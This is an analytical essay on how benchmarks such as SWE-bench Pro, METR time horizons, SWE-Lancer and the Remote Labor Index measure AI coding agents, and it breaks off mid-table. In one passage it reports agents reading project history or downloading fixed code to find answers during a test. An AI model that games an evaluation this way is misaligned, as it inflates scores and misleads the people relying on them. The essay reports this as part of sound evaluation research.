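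OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. That seems right for the last few points but less convincing for the rise from 33% to 75%, most of which must have come from problems outside the flawed group, where models have less need of memorised answers. An early check by Jimenez and colleagues also found little sign of memorisation. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the problems from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones. But that check predates wide discussion of the benchmark and can't rule out memorisation by the models of 2025. To test those models, researchers needed code that the models had not seen.

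### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to provide it with *SWE-Bench Pro*. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, assembled 1,865 problems from 41 projects in several programming languages. The 731 public problems come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which the researchers expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups. The rest are held back for later checks.

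The problems are also larger. The researchers excluded very small edits, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. On SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines.

Deng and colleagues tested models from both years in the same scaffold, with a limit of 50 turns. The public results in this table also have a spending limit of $2 a problem:

| Model | Public code | Private start-up code |
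|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (August 2025) | 25.9% | 15.7% |

In both columns, the best 2025 model solved about five times as many problems as GPT-4o. The models are very unlikely to have trained on the start-ups' code, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gain in the right-hand column. That gain is the clearest evidence in these benchmarks that the models really improved between 2024 and 2025.

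The factor of five is rough, though, because GPT-4o solved only about ten of the private problems, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. GPT-4o was also not the strongest coding model of 2024. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with GPT-4o's 33%, so measuring from Claude would probably show a smaller gain.

The limits on each run lowered the scores as well. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public problems with no spending limit and up to 250 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, more than twice its score under the tighter limits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any 2025 model on the leaderboard, at 45.9%.

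Some later descriptions of progress on Pro mix the two sets of limits. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score under the tight limits. Lifting them adds about 16 points for the same model at its high reasoning setting, more than a quarter of the reported rise.

The scaffold also affects scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain terminal scaffold. For GPT-5.4, the difference was only 4 points.

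CAIS also found agents looking up the answers during the test. Some environments contained the project's full history, including the human-written fix, and an agent could read it with an ordinary command. Others let the agent download the repaired code. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, and Epoch AI takes similar precautions on SWE-bench Verified. Looking up an answer inflates a score even if the model never saw the problem in training.

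### Errors in Pro's own tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. An automated review had flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as possibly faulty. Five software engineers then examined each flagged problem and judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the public set. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated each problem and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%.

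Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified. Tests required details that the description left out, or accepted only one way of solving the problem. The engineers also said that the tests for 9.4% of the problems checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. With this many faults in the benchmark, it is hard to tell from an 80% pass rate what share of the problems an agent solved.

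Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, tried to measure these errors. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 Pro problems at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the solutions the judge considered correct and accepted 8.5% of those it considered wrong. Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result and the judge can make mistakes, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's audit.

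To keep tests from rejecting valid solutions, Pro adds a list of requirements to each problem and, where needed, the names of functions that the tests call. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, a drop that Deng and colleagues attribute to such rejections. Agents on Pro thus receive much more precise instructions than a typical bug report contains, but the grading was still unreliable.

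### Problems newer than the models

A simpler way to avoid contamination is to use problems that did not exist when the developers trained the model. SWE-rebench does this by collecting recent GitHub issues. In its December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Flash solved 57.6% of the issues and Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored about 76% and 74% in the minimal scaffold.

The 18-point drop is an upper limit on what contamination might explain for these models only if the two sets of problems are equally hard, which nobody has shown. Still, models that could only repeat old fixes would score far below 57% on new issues. Fresh problems make trends harder to measure because last year's problems are no longer fresh. A fair comparison would run the 2024 models on the December 2025 problems. Until someone publishes one, the code from start-ups in SWE-bench Pro remains the better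 basis for comparing the two years.

Datacurve's DeepSWE, released in 2026, has 113 problems for 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's contributors wrote the problems from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects. The tests check what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. The reference solutions are also much longer, averaging 668 lines by Datacurve's count. In Datacurve's own audit, the tests rejected 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. DeepSWE came too late to track progress during 2024 and 2025, but it shows that the errors in Pro's tests are avoidable.

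### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a perfect test shows only that the code behaves correctly in the cases the test covers. A maintainer also has to consider whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions, and includes its own tests and documentation.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether it was ready to merge. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had completed these tasks in an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge.

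Four of those 15 submissions had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. The researchers estimated that a submission that passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

One passing submission, a function that splits text without cutting emoji in half, was useful but unfinished. It produced the same results as the human version, but it was longer, did not use a helper function already in the project, and lacked proper tests and documentation. Fixing it would take an estimated 15 minutes.

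Four passing submissions from one agent are too few to generalise from. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the two projects, which have unusually strict standards. METR's 2026 study had a much stronger design. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, ranging from the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They weren't told which changes came from AI, and almost all of the models' changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

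Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also mixed 47 of SWE-bench's human-written reference fixes in with the models' changes. The projects had merged all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes.

On this scale, the models' average test score was 24 points higher than their score from maintainers, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

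The human comparison rate is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, which is large either way.

Maintainers rejected many changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that did not follow the project's standards. They rejected others because the change broke something else or did not fix the reported problem, faults the tests had missed.

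METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise a change after its first review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept. This may help explain why maintainers accepted some of the passing changes in this study when METR's reviewers had accepted none in 2025. The size of the changes probably mattered too, since the human fixes averaged about 17 lines in the 2026 study and more than 500 in the earlier one.

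### Whether newer models narrowed the gap

Newer models produced more code that maintainers would accept. According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the changes that passed automated tests, depending on the model.

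But the study gives no sign that the gap between tests and maintainers shrank. The gap seems to have widened, since the adjusted maintainer score rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score. This result is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR leaves out GPT-5 and counts only models that were the best at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. The study also stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.5 or the models of 2026.

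The gap in points between the test score and the adjusted maintainer score can widen even if passing code is as usable as before. If the maintainer score is always half the test score, the gap is 15 points when a model passes 30% of the problems and 35 points when it passes 70%. Test scores would then overstate how much usable code agents produced by a factor of two in both years, but the ratio between the two years' scores would still be an accurate measure of how many times better the agents had become.

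## How human contractors are timed on the same tasks

METR pays people to do its tasks and times them, whereas the difficulty labels on SWE-bench Verified are only reviewers' estimates. Any errors in METR's human times carry over into time horizons, the best-known measure of how much agents improved.

### Who does the tasks, and under what rules

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, most of them from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. The third suite has 66 questions that take seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR staff answered these questions, and outside contractors did the longer tasks.

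The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR researcher David Rein explains in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that METR looks for people who might do such work in their jobs, because the time taken by a person picked at random would be fairly meaningless.

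Contractors generally get the same instructions, tools and computing environment as the agent. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and pays them for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and throws out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

Each HCAST task comes with a program that scores the result from 0 to 1, and contractors try to reach a target score, which an agent must also reach to pass. RE-Bench instead gives contractors eight hours to do as well as they can, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. RE-Bench contractors could use AI tools, so this bar may be higher than if they had worked unaided.

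METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three contractors finish in 40, 50 and 160 minutes, the geometric mean is 68 minutes and the ordinary average is 83. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts agents' results better. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

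Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of them successful, but they also give the same 286 successes for about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. The remaining hundred or so were probably RE-Bench attempts, which had no target to reach, so the success rate on HCAST was closer to 62% than to the combined 51%. The attempts and the short questions together took 2,529 hours. Another 21 HCAST tasks had only researchers' time estimates.

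METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, expanded the collection to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that humans typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

### A short, a medium and an eight-hour task

One of the shorter HCAST tasks, finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a simulation of moving molecules, takes people nine minutes. A medium-length task takes 56 minutes. The contractor gets example files showing data before and after a conversion, works out the rules, and writes a Python script that applies them.

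In one eight-hour task, the contractor is given a working Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. They have to make it 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of its functions. This work would be valuable on its own, whereas the nine-minute fix would normally be one small step in a larger job.

Short times are harder to interpret than long ones. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. At that rate, the nine-minute task involves roughly two to seven minutes of debugging.

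This may help explain a result from Nguyen and Fithian, who estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly harder for AI. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to move from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the growth in 2024 was probably easier to achieve than the same growth in 2025.

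### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Contractors start out knowing nothing about the project. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from the repository for METR's analysis code. None of the issues could have been in the models' training data, and METR's staff had to fix them anyway. The researchers split one issue in two because it contained unrelated work, which made six tasks.

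The researchers recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, had contractors attempt four of the six tasks, and ran GPT-4o, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 on all six, mostly five times each. Maintainers then graded the results as they would grade pull requests. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

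| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 1 | 235 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The smallest ratio, on issue 8, is too low because the contractor stopped after 113 minutes with a change that still needed work. The contractor on part 2 of issue 9 had a slightly different version of the task.

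Issue 11 was among the easiest for a maintainer, who only had to write simple comments in ten Python files. A contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the agents never completed it in about 30 runs. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods the project used. Some had to find out what DVC was, or remind themselves how a statistical technique called bootstrapping works. The agents had this knowledge but handled the wider context of a real codebase poorly.

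Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractor times predict the agents' results better than maintainer times do. A rough calculation supports them. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-4o at about nine minutes and that of o1 at 39 minutes, and 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long. Those figures are enough to work out the success rate METR's fitted curve would predict on the four issues that contractors attempted:

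| Model | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from contractor times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Both models did about as well as expected for tasks that take over an hour, and much worse than expected for tasks that take five to 20 minutes. The calculation treats partial scores as success rates, and four issues from one repository can't establish a general rule. But the two sets of predictions differ enough that the direction of the result is probably right.

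### What a contractor's hour is worth to an employer

Contractor times are a reasonable benchmark for agents because both start without knowledge of the project, but they are a poor guide to how much work an agent saves. When o1 fixed issue 1, it did work that took a contractor 81 minutes but would have taken the maintainer only five. Maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each submission, so o1 might have saved the maintainer a minute and a half.

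METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. It says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because professionals know much more about their own projects than the contractors know about the tasks.

Dividing every time horizon by 5 or 18 would be wrong, however, because the issues in the experiment were small jobs inside an existing project, where familiarity helps most. METR designs its regular tasks to need little background, though in the recordings contractors still spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. The contractors' skill may also offset their lack of background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are much better than the average software engineer, so an average engineer without background knowledge would take longer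 than the measured time. Engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster.

### Dropped failures, speed bonuses and uneven skill

METR ignores the time of contractors who fail. Suppose five people attempt a task, two finish in three and four hours, and the other three give up after six. METR would rate the task at about three and a half hours, though most of the five worked longer than that without success. The bias is largest for long tasks, where contractors often fail more than half the time.

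One reason to leave failures out is that some contractors failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, which doesn't show that the task is long. The pay scheme added to the problem, because a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or quitting and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models and got only 1.5 hours, even though METR was willing to pay for eight. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

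Survival analysis could make use of the failed attempts. It would treat six hours without success as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, much as a medical study uses data from patients who are still alive when it ends. The method assumes that people who quit would have eventually succeeded at about the same rate as those who carried on. That assumption fails when someone quits because they lack the expertise, and Rein thinks METR would need more attempts per task to use the failures well.

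The speed bonus also gives contractors little reason to write documentation or extra tests, because they are racing each other to a target score. The measured time therefore covers code that passes a check but that a maintainer might not merge. This is fair to the agents, which face the same check, but it makes the human time shorter than a professional would spend on finished work.

Contractors' skill may also differ from task to task. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, those tasks will appear shorter than if the contractors who did the easy tasks had done them. METR recruits for relevant expertise, so some matching is plausible, but its extent is unknown.

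### The long tasks are mostly guesses

Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, the range that the newest models have reached. The January 2026 collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. Those five are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the collection contains exactly five of these and all are rated at eight hours. If so, the eight hours is the time limit contractors worked under, not the time they needed to finish, and none of the 31 task lengths came from timing people until they succeeded.

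In one task, which METR probably never timed, the goal is to find two different inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns data into a short code. Published attacks on MD5 exist, but a person has to know which one applies and adapt it. A specialist might finish quickly while a good general programmer might never finish, so the time estimate depends heavily on who the estimator has in mind.

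In March, METR (2026) measured how noisy the human times are. It compared the times of contractors who had succeeded at the same task, and researchers' estimates with measured times where both existed. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts shrinks the factor of three to about 1.6 if their errors are independent. Estimates can't be averaged this way, so a task estimated at 12 hours might really take three hours or 48.

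Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest ratings include many that are rated too high, and METR expects most of its longest ratings to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the 50% time horizons of the best models by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

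Dropping failed attempts leads to underestimates of how long the long tasks take, while picking the highest of many noisy ratings leads to overestimates. The overestimate seems more likely to be the larger error because most of the long tasks have no measured times, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

Guessed task lengths became a more serious problem in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because guessed lengths are common among the long tasks.

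Timing people on more long tasks would be slow and expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than all the human attempts in the original study took combined.

### Which errors change the growth rate

For the question of how much agents improved, the absolute times matter less than how the errors vary with task length. Suppose two models released M months apart have time horizons H₁ and H₂. The doubling time between them is

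doubling time = M / log₂(H₂/H₁)

If contractors are slower than maintainers by the same factor c on every task, timing contractors makes both horizons c times as long. The c cancels in their ratio, cH₂/cH₁, so the doubling time is the same whichever group METR times.

An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel. METR's January 2026 update gives the November 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, one of 320 minutes. The table shows how three possible errors would change the doubling time between these two models:

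| Error in the human times | Corrected horizons | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 and 320 min | 6.5 | 3.8 months |
| All times twice too long | 1.8 and 160 min | 6.5 | 3.8 months |
| Only the long times twice too long | 3.6 and 160 min | 5.5 | 4.5 months |
| Only the long times twice too short | 3.6 and 640 min | 7.5 | 3.3 months |

The same error matters less over a longer period. The time horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 in 2019 (two seconds) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so one doubling more or fewer changes the doubling time by only about 8%. METR is therefore fairly relaxed about the long-run trend. But Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of the long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

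Time labels that are too short may have exaggerated the rate of progress measured on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to calculate time horizons and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The labels assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR's contractors took longer than the labels suggest, especially on the easiest issues. Underestimating the time needed for easy issues makes weaker models look worse than they are, so progress looks faster.

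*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far errors in the human times could change METR's results. METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong in November, calculated horizons and doubling times that account for failed attempts, the uncertainty from having few attempts, and the guessed lengths of tasks that no contractor completed.

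Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the trend. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, this would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole period.

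ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger contractors did the harder tasks, and asked METR for it. If they did, a typical contractor would take longer on the long tasks than METR's ratings indicate, and agents improved faster than METR estimates. If METR is right that its ratings for the longest tasks are mostly too high, agents improved more slowly. A twofold error in these ratings, in either direction, would still leave the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 between about three and five months.

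## Paid freelance jobs and equal time budgets as yardsticks

METR's contractor times show how much work a task involves, but not what a client would pay for it. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index, both from 2025, use freelance jobs with known prices. RE-Bench instead gives experts and agents the same number of hours on the same research problems.

### SWE-Lancer

In February 2025, Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million (*Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, 2025).

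In the coding jobs, the agent receives a description of a bug or a new feature, along with the code as it was before the freelancer worked on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, professional engineers wrote the tests for each job by hand, and every set of tests went through three independent reviews. The tests operate the finished program in a web browser, as a user would, so they should rarely fail a correct fix because a function has the wrong name, as SWE-bench's tests can.

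In the other jobs, the model chooses among several proposals for solving the same problem instead of writing code. It passes if its choice matches the answer key. With four proposals, a random guess would pass a quarter of the time, so these scores aren't comparable with the coding scores.

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the first models tested. eWeek's *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research* gives its score as 26.2%, which probably covers only the coding jobs. The later scores here come from the GPT-4.5 system card and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026):

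| Model | Coding jobs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 20% |
| Deep research (February 2025) | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 81.4% |

The pass rate nearly tripled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Some of that rise may come from OpenAI running the two newest models at their highest reasoning setting. The jobs had also been in use for most of a year by then, so contamination is possible. Scores could differ a lot even within one month, as they did between GPT-4.5 and deep research, an OpenAI agent built for long web searches.

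### Why dollars earned are not income

OpenAI also reports how much money each model "earned", which means the sum of the payouts for the jobs it passed. If job i paid vᵢ dollars, and xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the model's share of the money is

share earned = Σ vᵢxᵢ / Σ vᵢ

The share of money earned is a pass rate in which expensive jobs count for more. Suppose a benchmark has nine jobs that pay $100 each and one that pays $1,100. An agent that passes only the nine small jobs has a pass rate of 90% but earns 45% of the money, while an agent that passes only the large job earns 55%.

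On the real jobs, the two measures were closer. A post on the Cursor code editor's forum, *GPT-4.5 coding benchmarks (worse on SWE-Bench than Haiku!)*, credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36.1% of the jobs and $208,000. If those figures refer to Diamond, a $500,800 subset of SWE-Lancer, the model earned about 42% of the money.

Total earnings also combine two skills, coding and choosing among proposals. Each job carries the original freelancer's payout, so a model that only picks the right proposal gets credit for the price of the whole fix. GPT-4.5 earned $144,500 from choosing proposals and $41,625 from coding, so 78% of its total came from fixes it didn't write. Among the 2024 models, o1 earned $137,125 from choosing, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The newer o4-mini earned more from coding than GPT-4.5 did, at $56,375, but its total was far lower because it often misjudged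 the cause of the bug and earned at most $14,250 from choosing.

Clients also might not pay an agent these amounts. The freelancers had to find the client and win the job before they could start. If agents could do the same jobs for a few dollars, clients would soon stop offering the old prices. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was already shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

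### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether a client would accept an agent's work, because automated tests can't evaluate a logo or an animated film. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 projects, most from Upwork freelancers. Each consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the freelancer's finished work.

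The projects took more than 6,000 hours of work and cost $143,991 in total. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200, so a few large projects pull the averages up. Freelancers reported these figures themselves.

Three judges compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. To pass, the agent's version must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every acceptance. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

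| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 2.1% |
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 15.8% |

The 2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Manus, a general-purpose agent, led the first round with six accepted projects. The index can't measure the gain between 2024 and 2025 because it had no results for 2024 models and the 2025 scores were so close to zero.

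The rise during 2026 is clearer, but better models don't account for all of it. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the first tests probably understated what the models could do. Agents in the researchers' own scaffolds had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Claude Opus 4.5, tested later with better scaffolds and more time, still scored only about 4%.

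For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. It also set a spending limit of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The larger budget may therefore explain part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, though Fable 5's higher prices offset at least part of the extra money.

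### Software projects in a mostly visual benchmark

The 2.5% automation rate and GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified come from benchmarks that cover very different work. The index leans heavily towards video, 3D models, graphic design and architecture. It leaves out mobile and desktop apps, software testing and most server-side web work, partly because judges couldn't easily view the results in a browser. It also excludes several kinds of writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and this probably lowered the scores.

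The index includes some web development, games and data analysis, but Mazeika and colleagues give no separate rate for software. Their examples suggest agents did best when code was all the client needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a simple interactive chart for the web. Agents also built web games that worked, but the graphics were below a professional standard, so a client would reject them even if the code passed every test.

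Design and media projects often failed in more basic ways. Agents submitted eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Across all projects, 17.6% of submissions contained corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took freelancers longer. A model might produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Working time predicts difficulty much better for coding tasks, so the index is weak evidence for or against agents' ability to do software engineers' work.

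Even high scores would not measure everything a freelancer does. Brand and Burnham note that every brief is complete and self-contained, and that the agent never discusses it with the client. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees.

### Giving experts and agents the same hours

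Freelance jobs come with a price but no shared time limit. RE-Bench gives experts and agents the same time budget, and both can keep improving their scores until it runs out.

Whether an agent or an expert scores higher may depend on the time budget, so a claim that one beats the other means little without it. Suppose an agent reaches a score of 0.4 within an hour and then stops improving, while an expert spends two hours reading the code and then gains 0.1 an hour. The agent leads by 0.4 to 0 after two hours, but the expert leads by 0.6 to 0.4 after eight. Any further progress by the expert would widen the gap by hour 32.

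The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect short budgets to favour agents. A person needs time to read instructions and learn unfamiliar code, whereas a model can read a long file in seconds. Extra hours help whoever can learn from a failed idea and try a better one, but an agent that keeps repeating failed actions, as GPT-4 often did, would waste them.

An agent can also spend a long time budget on many fresh attempts. If a one-hour attempt has a 10% chance of reaching a target, eight independent attempts have a 57% chance and 32 have a 97% chance. This only works if the agent can tell which attempt is best and doesn't make the same mistake every time. Equal time budgets also differ in cost, because an expert's hour is usually much more expensive than an agent's.

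### The cost of an accepted job

When each attempt has the same chance of being accepted, the expected cost of a success, including failures and checks, is

cost per accepted job = (cost per attempt + checking cost) / acceptance rate

Mazeika and colleagues put the average cost of an attempt at $2.34, and a judge took 11.4 minutes on average to check one. If the judge costs $30 an hour, each check costs $5.70, bringing the total to $8.04 per attempt. At Manus's acceptance rate of 2.5%, an accepted job therefore costs about $322. That is more than the $200 median price of hiring a freelancer, although a single attempt without checking costs about a hundredth of that price.

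Attempting and checking each of the 240 projects once would cost about $1,930 in total, more than the $1,720 that freelancers had charged for the projects Manus completed. The size of this loss is approximate because the $2.34 is an average over several agents.

The index's own measure of savings, "autoflation", avoids this problem by counting only the cost of the cheapest successful option for each project, human or AI. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. A client could save that much only by knowing in advance which agent would succeed at which project.

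A client who tries an agent first and hires a contractor if it fails always pays for the attempt and the check, but saves the contractor's price when the agent succeeds. Trying the agent is worthwhile only if

acceptance rate > (cost per attempt + checking cost) / contractor's price

With the same $5.70 check, the agent would need these acceptance rates to break even:

| Cost per attempt | $200 job (median) | $633 job (average) |
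|---|---|---|
| $2.34 | 4% | 1.3% |
| $50 | 28% | 9% |
| $150 | 78% | 25% |

If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, its 15.8% would be too low even for an average-priced job. It probably spent less, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. Clients can also do better by giving agents only the kinds of work that agents usually get right.

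Checking the work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted its threshold to match human decisions about older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was crude and malformed.

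For small software jobs, checking can cost far more than the agent. Vals AI lists pass rates and costs for models on SWE-bench Verified, all in the same minimal scaffold. The last column adds a ten-minute review by a developer who costs $60 an hour:

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass | With a $10 review |
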